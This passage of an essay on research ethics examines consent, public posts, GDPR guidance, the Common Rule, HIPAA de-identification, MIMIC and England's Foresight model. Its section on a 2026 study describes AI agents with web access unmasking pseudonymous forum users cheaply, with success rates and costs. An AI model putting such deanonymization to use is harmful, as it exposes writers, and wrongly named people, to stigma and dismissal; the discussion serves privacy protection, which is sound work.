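If posting isn't consent, researchers could ask users for it, but this is difficult even in a small study and infeasible with hundreds of thousands of people. *Identifying Patients With Inflammatory Bowel Disease on Twitter*, a 2022 study, had only 722 users to contact, and even that looked laborious or impossible because some might be unreachable.

People who consented would also differ from those who didn't. *A content analysis on the perceptions of LGBTQ+ (centred) health care* gives this selection bias as a reason for not seeking consent. In some studies, the request itself might be unwelcome. *A thematic analysis of UK COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy discussions on Twitter* describes seeking consent as "impracticable and possibly intrusive".

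The bias is worst when a study might embarrass its subjects. People who run harassment campaigns or networks of fake accounts would refuse consent, so researchers checking whether a platform removes abuse would be left with posts from users who follow its rules. If the platform's permission were also necessary, the platform could block the research. Charleston warns against such "indirect censorship of important research".

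This is a strong case against requiring each writer's permission, but it doesn't rule out review or telling people what a study involves. Coffin suggests public notices, ways to opt out and advisory boards drawn from the community. In Fiesler and Proferes's survey, 79.5% of respondents would want to know if a study used their tweet, and several said being told would be enough.

### Two hard cases

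In May 2016, Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, locations and answers to personal questions on topics such as sex. They had scraped the profiles in violation of the site's terms. One of the researchers, Emil Kirkegaard, was asked whether they had tried to anonymise the data and replied that it was already public. Michael Zimmer, a scholar of internet research ethics, pointed out that people could choose to show their profiles only to logged-in users, so the scraper had probably collected some that weren't open to everyone.

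The tests used by American universities give different results for this case. Maine would require review because of the log-in, and UMass Amherst because of the site's terms. Under Charleston's access test, a large dating site that any adult can join is public, though the risk of disclosure would probably still lead to review. These tests don't address the most objectionable part of the release. OkCupid members answered intimate questions so that the site could match them with possible partners, and the researchers put the answers in a file that an employer or relative could search by username. Even if everyone online had been able to see every profile, the fourth premise of the publicity argument would have been false, because the release gave strangers an ability they hadn't had before.

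OkCupid's users knew that other people read their profiles. In the second case, scientists published material under their own names without knowing it. Most authors who submit to arXiv, a repository of more than 3 million scientific papers, upload the source files for their papers, and anyone can download them. These files may contain comments that don't appear in the paper, such as arguments between co-authors, abandoned paragraphs or rude remarks about rivals, and some files contain passwords.

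Pennekamp and colleagues compare three recent studies of these files, including their own. Apruzzese and Fass examined the files of 600,000 submissions and found that 27% of the uploaded data was not needed to produce the papers. Pennekamp's team scanned the entire collection for secrets such as private keys. Dubniczky and colleagues used language models to look for leaks in 100,000 submissions.

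All three teams reported overall figures for the comments without pointing to individual papers, and none tried the passwords, but otherwise their practices differed. Only two opened a small sample of linked Google documents to see whether outsiders could read them. Dubniczky's team was the only one that didn't notify affected authors, and it gave no reason. Pennekamp's team withheld its analysis code so that nobody could use it to find embarrassing files.

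The comments in the arXiv source files are public by the usual tests. Anyone can read them without an account, and the authors deliberately uploaded the files and granted an irrevocable licence to distribute them. arXiv's privacy policy makes authors responsible for removing anything they don't want to publish. Yet some authors told Pennekamp's team that they hadn't known the source files were available. A board could fairly call their expectation of privacy unreasonable. If it called the expectation reasonable, the comments would be private information that is publicly available, and the study could be exempt. Either way, the study would probably not need full review.

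Authors can't do much after posting a file to arXiv that contains something private. They can change a leaked password, but arXiv keeps old versions and rarely removes anything. Research can make this worse by making a remark buried among millions of files easy to find. Pennekamp and colleagues give the example of the comment "we fudged certain numbers". It might be a confession, a joke or a note about an abandoned draft, and any of the paper's several named authors could have written it. Pennekamp and colleagues recommend treating public availability as the start of the ethical assessment, and requiring stronger evidence before naming anyone when a mistake would do more harm.

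### Public posts in European law

In the European Union, a public post by an identifiable person is still personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a researcher who collects it. Using a public post can be easier to justify than using a private one.

In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out what this means for researchers in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. Under the guidelines, a university that wanted to train a model on the depression posts would first need a legal basis, which needn't be consent. A public university may be able to rely on a research task that the law assigns to it. A private institute can often rely on its "legitimate interest" in research. It must weigh that interest against the writers' interests and reasonable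 expectations, though genuine research counts heavily in its favor.

Health information needs a further justification, because the GDPR generally prohibits its use. The prohibition also covers inferences about sensitive facts, such as a label marking a writer as depressed. One justification is that the person has "manifestly" made the information public. The EDPB says the person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to let the general public see it, so a friend's post about the person's illness doesn't count. Researchers should check the platform's settings to see whether users actively chose to make their posts public.

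In one of the EDPB's examples, a psychology institute studies young adults on a platform where profiles are public only if users choose to make them so. The institute may use the health information in the public profiles. It replaces identifying details with codes, informs the users through the platform and lets them object. The hypothetical team would have more difficulty, because revealing one health fact doesn't make others public. A forum member who mentions sleeping badly has probably not published the diagnosis that a model infers. The team might instead need explicit consent or a national law that permits such research.

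The research team would also have to inform the writers, including about new information it generates, such as a psychological diagnosis (the EDPB's own example). A team can skip individual notices if they would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, but it should still post a public notice, such as on a website. Under European law, the publicity argument therefore fails, but researchers do not need everyone's permission. The law also limits people's power to block research about them. For example, the EDPB would let researchers who study reports of child abuse avoid notifying the alleged abusers, who would be bound to object. Separate EU rules from July 2025 govern how very large platforms must share data with vetted researchers.

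The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are stricter in tone but cover only private entities. They don't cover a public university that scrapes a forum, though the GDPR still applies. For companies, the suggested safeguards include avoiding sites that clearly oppose scraping and sites that structurally contain certain types of data. A depression forum might well be in the second group. The EDPB leaves some room for companies that collect sensitive information incidentally while trying to avoid it, but that wouldn't help a company that scraped the forum to get such information.

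Both texts are consultation drafts, and neither appears to have a final version yet. The board took comments on the research guidelines until 25 June 2026 and on the scraping guidelines until 30 October. Meta (2026) asked for substantial changes to the research draft, arguing that parts of it are inconsistent with binding EU law or exceed the board's powers.

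## When text identifies the person who wrote it

Under the Common Rule, a study of private text, such as messages from a closed support group, involves human subjects only if the text is identifiable. Identifiability matters less to whether the rule applies to studies of public text, but it still affects what can happen to the writers once a team releases the data.

### What "readily ascertained" means

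Under HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), private information is identifiable if the subject's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator or associated with the information". Borderline cases depend on the word "readily", which *Can I have your data?*, a paper on sharing brain scans, points out the rule doesn't define. The National Cancer Institute (2019) calls the phrase subjective in its advice to grant applicants. Meeder and Doerr (2025) write in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that, in practice, boards look for details that would quickly show the investigator who someone is, such as a name or home address.

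The test also depends on who the investigators are, because it covers only what they could find out, not what a determined stranger could. HHS counts everyone who helps conduct the research as an investigator. A computer scientist in another state may be unable to tell which nurse wrote an unsigned diary about a hospital ward, while anyone who worked there might easily recognize the writer. If a former colleague of the nurse joined the research team, the diary could become identifiable.

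People often confuse four terms for text without a name on it:

- **Anonymous** text has no name attached, and nobody, including the researcher, can trace it to its writer.
- **Pseudonymous** text appears under an invented name, such as a Reddit username. If the writer keeps the name, readers can gather everything posted under it.
- **Coded** text has a number or symbol in place of the name, and someone holds a key that links the two.
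- **De-identified** text is text from which someone has removed names and other revealing details. The term describes what someone did to the text, not whether it worked.

Most "anonymous" forums are pseudonymous. Each user has a lasting username, and five years of posts under it may mention a town, an employer and a child's illness, which together could identify the writer. The National Cancer Institute tells applicants that a study of a message board "where all users post anonymously" has no human subjects, because none of the data are identifiable. That is true of a board where posts carry no names and reveal nothing about who wrote them, but it is doubtful for a pseudonymous one.

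Official guidance is clearest for coded data. Under 2018 HHS guidance, they count as non-identifiable if the investigators can't readily work out who the people are. An agreement that the key holder will never give the investigators the key while those people are alive is enough, and no board has to review the agreement. This applies only to secondary use, not to information a team collects directly from people. If a researcher unexpectedly learns who someone in a coded file is, the project becomes human-subjects research and needs an exemption or a review.

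*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* describes a weakness in the guidance as it applies to brain scans. Software can reconstruct a face from a scan of the head and match it to public photographs, so locking away the key may not protect anyone. Distinctive writing poses the same problem, because it can identify the writer without the key. HHS mentions identification through "some other means", but all its examples concern control of the key.

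### Recording data without identifiers

Researchers often have to see names before they can leave them out of their records. The exemption at section 46.104(d)(4)(ii) allows a team to open private, identifiable information if it meets three conditions, which the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* lists. The team must record the information so that nobody can readily ascertain identities "directly or through identifiers linked to the subjects", must not contact the subjects, and must not re-identify them. Since the 2017 revision, the exemption also covers records that don't exist yet when the team proposes the study.

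Suppose a moderator lets the hypothetical depression team into a private group. The team copies the posts and replaces each username with a random number. If it keeps a list matching the numbers to members' names, it fails the recording condition. If it keeps no such list, it seems to qualify, but it still has the exact text of the posts.

A verbatim quotation can undo the exemption's protection. If the original page is open to search engines, anyone who searches for a distinctive sentence may find it, along with the username, the date, the writer's other posts and perhaps a photograph or real name. The random number then doesn't protect the writer, because the sentence itself identifies them. Thousands of people have written "I couldn't sleep again", but a paragraph about a divorce, a move to a small town and a new drug probably appears only once on the internet. Outsiders would struggle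 to trace a quotation from a closed group, but any of its members could search for it.

A strict board could refuse the exemption whenever a search for the recorded text leads to a named profile. If the search leads only to a pseudonym, the decision depends on how easily the team could identify the person behind it. Researchers who publish a handful of quotations can paraphrase them and check that searches no longer find the source. This is much harder for a team that wants to release 200,000 posts, and rewording them might remove the signals the model is supposed to learn.

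The promise not to re-identify subjects also binds only the investigator, not the people who later download the dataset. SACHRP thought that researchers make subjects an "implicit promise" that nobody will connect the data to them in future, and that this promise is very hard to keep when others can combine datasets. Some technical protections make the promise much safer, but they are complex and often make the data less useful. The committee expected researchers to avoid them unless regulators interpreted the rule as requiring them.

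### From film ratings to forum posts

Computer scientists have known for decades that removing names may not hide people. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex together could single out 87% of the US population. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on IMDb, using only a few of each person's preferences. Another team found that four places and times could single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records.

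Together, these details can identify a person even without a name. However, the attacks needed data in tables. Most people who posted under a pseudonym were safe because tracing someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator hours, and nobody would take the trouble.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, remove this protection. The main test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and almost always declined to guess in the rest. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

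Two smaller tests used Reddit. The agent identified 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life and misidentified 5. Among 36 people who discussed their careers, it identified 9 and misidentified 1. Many of their comments were about software engineering in general and didn't mention employers or projects.

The researchers could check these answers because all these people had revealed their identities somewhere. Another test involved people whose names had been withheld. The AI company Anthropic had released partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers checked these by hand and judged 9 to be right, though they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify this. Scientists are also unusually easy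 to find this way, because their papers are online under their names.

The biggest limitation, which Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page has little reason to hide an employer or a city. Success also depended heavily on how much people had written. In one experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two sets and tried to match them. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In an earlier study they cite, language models did well at identifying people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions.

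Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the test easier. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the results, because performance improved when the models did more reasoning. They used models from late 2025 and expect later ones to let almost anyone carry out such attacks.

The conclusion that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online" is too strong for someone who has left a few bland comments. It is probably about right for someone who has described their life under one username for years, as people on support forums often do.

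### Counting the people named

Recall is the share of findable people whom an attacker names correctly, and precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right.

An attacker who used the agent on 1,000 pseudonymous authors, all of them findable, would correctly name 250 at a recall of 25%. At a precision of 72%, the attacker would give about 347 names in total (250 ÷ 0.72), of which about 97 would be wrong. These are the lowest recall and precision from the agent's Hacker News and Reddit tests, though they come from two different tests. At the study's prices, the attack would cost $1,000 to $4,000.

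If the text came from a depression forum, the attacker now believes that 97 people who may never have visited it are depressed. Neither the attacker nor an employer who sees the list can tell which names are wrong. The people wrongly named have no posts to delete and no reason to suspect that anything has happened. An attack's inaccuracy therefore shouldn't reassure a review board much, and a board that asks only whether an attacker could find the study's subjects will overlook these people.

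Wrong names could make up a larger share of the agent's guesses on ordinary accounts. Lermen and colleagues argue that their results may overstate recall for such accounts, but that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over. In the Hacker News test, the agent wrongly named about 7% of people. If it wrongly named the same share of 1,000 writers who were more careful, and correctly named only 10%, it would produce 100 right names and about 74 wrong ones.

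An attacker can make fewer errors by naming someone only when the evidence is strong. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, they correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles, and 99% of the matches they made were right. For 1,000 people, that would be about 451 right names and 5 wrong ones. But every profile in that experiment had a matching account to find, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

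### Whether a cheap attack makes text identifiable

In plain English, a name that can be found in a few minutes for $4 is "readily" ascertained. The agencies behind the Common Rule took a narrower view when they explained the 2017 revision in the Federal Register (2017). They wrote that investigators hold identifiable information only once they apply an identifying technique to it, not merely because they could. The agencies were thinking of techniques such as whole genome sequencing. If the same view applied to text, a closed group's posts would stay non-identifiable as long as the research team didn't use an agent to identify the writers, regardless of what strangers might do after the posts are released.

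This is hard to reconcile with the definition, which covers identities that "may" readily be ascertained, but it has a practical justification. If the existence of a technique were enough to make data identifiable, almost any dataset about people might qualify, and boards would have to review much harmless work. The agencies thought it inappropriate to extend the rule to low-risk activities without good reason to think there was a problem. The 2026 results provide such a reason, at least for long posting histories.

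Meeder and Doerr think the standard is losing its meaning altogether. They argue that almost all data can be re-identified, and that boards that judge risk by whether a file contains names are performing a "theater of anonymity". Checking for names is inadequate, but results in Lermen and colleagues' experiments ranged from 3% to 67%, which suggests that datasets differ greatly. A board can therefore still usefully ask how easy it would be to find the people in a particular dataset.

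Lermen and colleagues suggest that, before releasing a dataset, researchers test whether AI agents can identify the people in it. The exemption for data recorded without identifiers discourages this test, because a team that identifies its own subjects, even to check its safeguards, breaks its promise not to re-identify them. The team would probably have to submit the test for review or run it on volunteers who agree to it. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, who released neither their code nor their processed data.

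### Traits nobody disclosed

Software can infer a lot about a writer without finding a name. Lermen and colleagues describe 2024 work by Staab and others in which language models inferred people's location, occupation and income from their writing with high accuracy. In 2025, Du and others reported 85–92% accuracy for a system that extracts personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts. Xin and others found that after commercial software removed personal details from medical records and chatbot conversations, someone with outside information could still infer sensitive facts from the remaining text.

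These results don't show that a model can diagnose depression as well as it can infer a person's city, since a diagnosis is harder to infer and to check. But even a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone if anyone connects it to them.

SACHRP had such inferences in mind when it worried about "virtual subjects". It asked whether people would see them as violating their privacy, and recommended that the health secretary consider whether identifiability is still a useful way to set the limits of federal protection.

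Once a research team releases its data, inferred traits can expose writers to embarrassment or dismissal by helping others identify them. Each correct inference narrows down who the writer could be. A post by a depressed person could come from millions of people, but if the writer is also a veterinary nurse in a particular small town, it might come from only one or two. These harms are less likely if the team keeps the list of inferred traits secure, because someone would have to identify the writer first.

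### Models that repeat their training text

A language model is trained to predict text, and it can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data almost word for word. This is called memorization, and it is more likely when the passage appears many times in the data. A team that releases a model but not its training data may therefore still release some of the text, with the same risks as quoting it verbatim.

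The hypothetical team withholds its 50,000 clinical notes but releases a model trained on them. The privacy risk depends on the kind of model. A model that only answers "signs of depression" or "no signs" can't output a note, though someone who already has a note may be able to test whether the team trained on it. A model that writes text could also reproduce passages from the notes. Removing names and repeated passages before training reduces the risk, but a memorized passage can still describe someone recognisable.

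The exemption covers how an investigator "records" information and doesn't mention models. A board could treat a model as a record and ask whether anyone could extract identifying text from it. It could instead treat the model as a product of the study and review only the team's files, but then it would overlook the only thing the team releases.

According to Lermen and colleagues, privacy researchers have begun to shift their focus from memorization to profiling and inference. This makes sense because an attacker can use a model to profile anyone whose text is available, whether or not the model was trained on it. However, memorization is still the more direct concern for a board reviewing a model trained on confidential notes.

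### The duty to re-examine identifiability

The 2017 revision was written with the expectation that the meaning of "identifiable" would change. It left the definition almost untouched but required the agencies that follow the rule to re-examine it within a year and at least every four years after that, with help from experts in data matching and re-identification. On the same schedule, the agencies must assess which techniques can make unidentified data identifiable, and publish a list of them after public comment. Even counting from January 2019, the general compliance deadline for the revised rule, the first round was due by January 2020 and the second by January 2024.

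The agencies appear to have missed both deadlines. SACHRP called the re-examination overdue in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's April 2026 overview describes the duty and the concern that AI makes re-identification easier, but doesn't mention a completed re-examination or a list. The agencies might have discussed the definition without announcing it, but they can't have adopted a list that way, because the rule requires public comment first.

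Since then, HHS has lost people who might have done the work. It ended SACHRP in March 2025 and that July dismissed Molly Klote, the director of OHRP, after six months in the job. *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new employee to study parts of the revised rule.

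A list of techniques that can identify people might not do much to protect those who wrote released text. The agencies wrote in the Federal Register that researchers might be able to use a listed technique only with consent or a review board's waiver. If the list included AI agents that identify writers, it would restrain researchers but not a stranger who downloaded a dataset. Guidance that treated long histories of pseudonymous text as identifiable would do more. Studies of closed groups and private chats would then involve human subjects, though some might still qualify for an exemption. Most studies of open forums would still avoid full review, since boards usually treat those posts as public.

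## Clinical notes and other health records

Clinical notes are private on any reading of the Common Rule, so researchers who use them can't argue that the text was already public. Patients also have to provide the information to get care, while people who post on a depression forum do so voluntarily.

Notes are also harder to strip of identifying details than the rest of a health record. Hospitals keep names, dates of birth, diagnosis codes and test results in separate table columns, so a researcher can remove the names by deleting the column that holds them. In a note, a name can appear anywhere. A nurse might write that the patient's son Tom, who runs the bakery on Mill Street, is worried about her drinking. That sentence gives the name, job and work location of someone who isn't a patient.

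Researchers want clinical notes because they contain details that medical codes leave out. For example, a code may record a depressive episode but not that the patient stopped sleeping after losing a job. Free text holds "vital information for understanding health outcomes", according to a comment in King's College London's *Researchers investigate ability of their new AI tool to predict medical events*.

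Leaving out free-text notes doesn't make a health record anonymous. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used the coded records of 2,125,549 adults in north-west England, with no free text. Patients with any recorded contact with a general practitioner (GP) had an average of 1,010 coded events, and two people are very unlikely to share a history that long.

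### How a US hospital's notes reach a model

The main US law on health records is the Privacy Rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds insurers and most hospitals and doctors. The Congressional Research Service explains that they generally can't use or disclose identifiable records for research without the patient's written authorization, unless an IRB or a privacy board waives that requirement. A privacy board's members must have varied backgrounds, and at least one must have no tie to the hospital or the research sponsor.

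HIPAA also lets a hospital share records for research after removing some or all of the identifying details.

| Route | What the team receives | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Full notes | Each patient signs a form that describes the use |
| Waiver | The identifiable notes the study needs | An IRB or privacy board finds minimal risk to privacy, and finds that the study isn't practicable without the waiver and the records |
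| Limited dataset | Notes without names, contact details or record numbers, but with dates, towns and postcodes | The team signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone |
| De-identification by list | Notes without 18 kinds of identifier | The hospital doesn't know of any way the remaining text could identify a patient |
| De-identification by expert | Whatever the expert approves | A qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small |

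The 18 identifiers include names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. They cover relatives, employers and household members as well as patients, so Tom's name and Mill Street would have to go. It is less clear whether his bakery would. The list doesn't mention occupations, but it ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, which could include being the only baker in a town.

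Once a hospital has de-identified its records by either method, HIPAA no longer restricts them. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, reports a study that used TriNetX Dataworks, a commercial database covering about 75 million patients, to train a model to predict whose asthma would get worse. The paper describes the study as exempt from informed consent because the data already existed, the team had no contact with patients, and an expert had certified the de-identification.

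The expert's determination was last refreshed in December 2020. HIPAA sets no expiry date, so the team could lawfully rely on it, but the tools for matching records to people have improved greatly since. The study used structured data, so the attacks on free text described earlier don't apply to it directly. The risk of re-identification would be greater if a hospital relied on an equally old determination for clinical notes.

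"De-identified" under HIPAA and "non-identifiable" under the Common Rule are separate tests, and a record can pass one and fail the other. A doctor on the research team may recognise a former patient from a note that contains none of HIPAA's 18 identifiers. Conversely, a limited dataset is still protected health information under HIPAA, but a board may decide that the investigators can't readily tell who is in it.

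### What the health-privacy exemption leaves out

A team that receives identifiable notes can often avoid a full review under the Common Rule. The exemption at section 46.104(d)(4)(iii) covers secondary research when HIPAA already regulates the investigators' use of the records. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption is meant to minimise duplicate regulation.

HIPAA and the Common Rule overlap only partly. A board that waives authorization under HIPAA considers confidentiality, asking whether the team has an adequate plan to protect identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and whether it has promised in writing not to pass the information on improperly. A board applying the Common Rule would also weigh the risks against the value of the knowledge and consider whether the choice of subjects is fair.

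If a hospital's own researchers use the exemption to train a depression model on its notes, an IRB may still see the project, because someone has to waive HIPAA's authorization requirement. But HIPAA doesn't require the IRB to ask who will be able to use the model afterwards, or whether it will overlook depression in patients whose clinicians describe it differently. If the researchers use de-identified notes instead, there may be no review at all.

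The exemption applies only where HIPAA governs the investigators themselves. If the hospital sends identifiable notes to a company or university department that HIPAA doesn't cover, the team there can't use the exemption. Outside researchers may therefore face closer review than the hospital's own data team would for the same work.

A Common Rule review might not change much. SACHRP expected boards to treat the few AI studies that do need review as minimal risk and to waive consent for most of them. The committee was more worried about what researchers tell patients when they do ask for consent. If a consent form says that the team will remove identifiers before sharing data, SACHRP wanted the form to disclose that people might still be identified later.

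### What automatic de-identification misses

Millions of notes are too many to check by hand, so hospitals use software to find and remove identifiers. The usual measure of its success is recall, the share of identifiers it catches.

De-identification software with high recall can still miss many identifiers. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes with ten identifiers in each, and its software removes 99% of the 100,000 identifiers. About 1,000 remain. If the misses are independent, each note has a 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, chance of containing no identifiers, so roughly 956 notes still contain at least one. At the same rates, the 50,000 notes in the hypothetical depression study would retain about 5,000 identifiers, spread across about 4,780 notes.

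Missed identifiers probably cluster. Software that can't parse one clinic's letterhead will fail on every letter from that clinic, so 1,000 misses would fall in fewer notes than if they were independent. This lowers the risk for most patients but raises it for that clinic's patients, because several details left in one note can identify someone when a single detail wouldn't.

Real systems can catch fewer than 99% of identifiers. In 2008, Neamatullah and colleagues tested pattern-matching software on 1,836 nursing notes that they hadn't used to develop it. It caught an estimated 94.3% of identifiers and missed 90, none of which was a patient's name. In the example of 10,000 notes with ten identifiers each, that recall would leave 5,700 identifiers spread across about 4,440 notes. The nursing notes averaged fewer than one identifier each, so the example overstates the problem for short notes.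 It may be more realistic for a long discharge summary full of dates and doctors' names.

The software is old, and newer systems can use context that pattern-matching ignores. Even so, a recall figure from one hospital may not hold at another, where staff use different abbreviations. A board should ask for a test on a sample of the notes the team will actually use, with separate results for names, dates and places, because a date left in a note matters much less than a surname.

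More aggressive software also deletes more text that doesn't identify anyone. About a quarter of what the 2008 system removed from the notes used to develop it wasn't identifying. If a program mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname, it deletes a diagnosis. Instead of deleting identifiers, some teams replace each one with a realistic fake, so that a reader can't tell a real name the software missed from the invented ones around it.

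De-identification software doesn't remove identifying details that it isn't designed to detect. For example, a note about a woman hurt in a well-known ferry accident can identify her even without a name or date.

### MIMIC

The Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC) is one of the most widely used shared collections of hospital records. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 40,000 patients in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and includes about two million notes. The IRBs of the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology approved the project. They waived individual consent because the project didn't affect anyone's care and the team had de-identified the records.

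The obligations of people who download MIMIC come mostly from its access terms. They must complete a course in human-subjects research, obtain approval as a credentialed user and sign a data use agreement. The licence from PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, requires them to keep the data secure, use it only for lawful scientific research and not share access with anyone. They must also promptly report the location of any information that might identify a person, evidently because PhysioNet expects that de-identification missed some identifiers.

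Commercial language models have made the ban on sharing harder to apply, because pasting a note into a chatbot sends it to another company. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) said that the data use agreement prohibited this, but suggested that researchers who wanted to use GPT models do so through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service if they opted out of human review of their data.

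PhysioNet's current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is more cautious. It recommends no particular company and strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own machines. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that the service doesn't keep the data, train on it or let staff read it. The guidance warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may keep logs or temporary copies, and tells researchers to avoid any service whose practices they can't fully verify.

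The guidance is somewhat inconsistent, because it repeats that the agreement forbids sending the data through an outside company's API and then sets conditions for doing so. Few academics can inspect a cloud company's logs, so a cautious reader would conclude that only local models are safe. PhysioNet can't check what the services do either, and leaves compliance to the researcher.

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) also says to treat any derived dataset or model as sensitive, and to share it only through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. If the hypothetical depression team's notes came from MIMIC, releasing its model outside PhysioNet would break this rule. Because the rule covers every derived model, even one that only outputs a yes or no, it is simple to follow but stricter than the risk of some models justifies.

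### Foresight

A much larger project in England uses Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's future health events in roughly the way a chatbot predicts the next word. Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025) describe in *Foresight* how the team turns each person's history into a sequence of coded events and time markers. Given the start of a history, the model can generate several possible continuations, which the team can use to estimate how likely an outcome is.

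An earlier version of Foresight used hospital notes. According to *Foresight* (2022), the sources included MIMIC-III and records from two London hospital trusts. One was the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, where a research ethics committee had approved the de-identified database as a whole. Patients could opt out, and an oversight committee had to approve access.

The national version of Foresight did not use clinicians' notes, but it covered nearly everyone in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data included about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, or roughly 175 per person. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, which neither the records nor the trained model could leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the records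 or the model. The team hoped to add clinicians' notes later.

Some of the records came from GPs, who had supplied them for research on Covid-19. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is legally responsible for its own patients' records. When the project was publicised in May 2025, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they hadn't known that NHS England was using the data to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that their joint committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator. NHS England paused the project in June while its data protection officer conducted a review.

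The college's main complaint was about purpose. Its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). Secure computers don't resolve that objection, because data can be kept secure and still be used in ways the doctors didn't agree to.

Foresight went through an approval process, but not the one the doctors expected. An NHS research ethics committee had approved the wider Covid research programme in 2020. In *NHS*, an answer given in Parliament for the government, Merron (2025) listed eight reviews of the data-sharing agreement by an independent advisory group and two consultations with a group representing the medical profession. Individual projects went to the research consortium's own board, where NHS England's representative had to agree to each one.

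All ten of those reviews took place between June 2020 and November 2022. medConfidential, a group that campaigns on medical privacy, says Foresight began only in 2023 in its complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). If that date is right, the outside advisers approved a general programme of Covid research before anyone proposed this model. medConfidential also reports that NHS England sent the consortium's other pending projects to its own advisory group in June 2025, and that the advisers didn't support most of them at first.

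The complaint also disputes that the data were anonymous. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a pseudonym, but left the dates of medical events. A woman who has given birth three times probably has a unique set of dates, and anyone who used them to find her record could see everything else in it. The point is sound, and pseudonymised data count as personal data under the ICO's guidance. But an attacker would need access to the secure environment as well as the dates, so patients' privacy depends mainly on who can use that environment and what they can take out of it.

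Foresight remains paused. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes a paper that the researchers posted in August 2026, which says that when they lost access they had trained several versions of the model and begun to evaluate them, but hadn't asked to take any results out of the environment. The campaigners also say that the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data and accepted its view that Foresight was Covid research, a view they reject. They are hostile to the project, and there appears to be no public report to check their account against. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

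The same group says a new government direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the pandemic GP data. That could remove the original obstacle to a project like Foresight, but medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says nobody has submitted it for fresh approval.

### Consent, opt-outs and the case for light review

The best argument for letting researchers use records without consent is that asking for consent can cause selection bias. This bias also affects studies of tweets, and it can be severe among patients. Canada's stroke registry initially asked patients for permission, and Tu and colleagues reported the results in 2004. Even in the second phase, only about half of eligible patients joined. Among those who joined, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't. Staff often couldn't ask the sickest patients because they had died, left or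 were too ill to answer. A model trained only on the registry would have greatly underestimated how deadly strokes are.

The bias introduced by asking for consent varies in size and isn't always predictable. In 2009, Kho and colleagues reviewed studies of consent for the use of medical records and found differences between people who agreed and people who didn't, but the differences had no consistent direction. This is a problem for researchers, because they can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

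Large collections also include people whom smaller ones miss. NHS England argued that Foresight's whole-population data would let researchers study minority groups and rare diseases. This is plausible, and requiring consent from 57 million people would have ended the project. But no results had left the secure environment when the publicity began, so the benefits were still only predicted. A board should give more weight to benefits that have been demonstrated.

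An opt-out lets researchers keep most of the data and lets patients who object leave, but it works only if patients know about it, and most never hear of the studies that use their records. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that, after a campaign against an earlier plan to collect GP records in England, more than 107,000 people opted out in May 2021 and nearly 1.3 million in June. People's views of such projects can't have changed that much in a month, so many had probably just learned that they had a choice.

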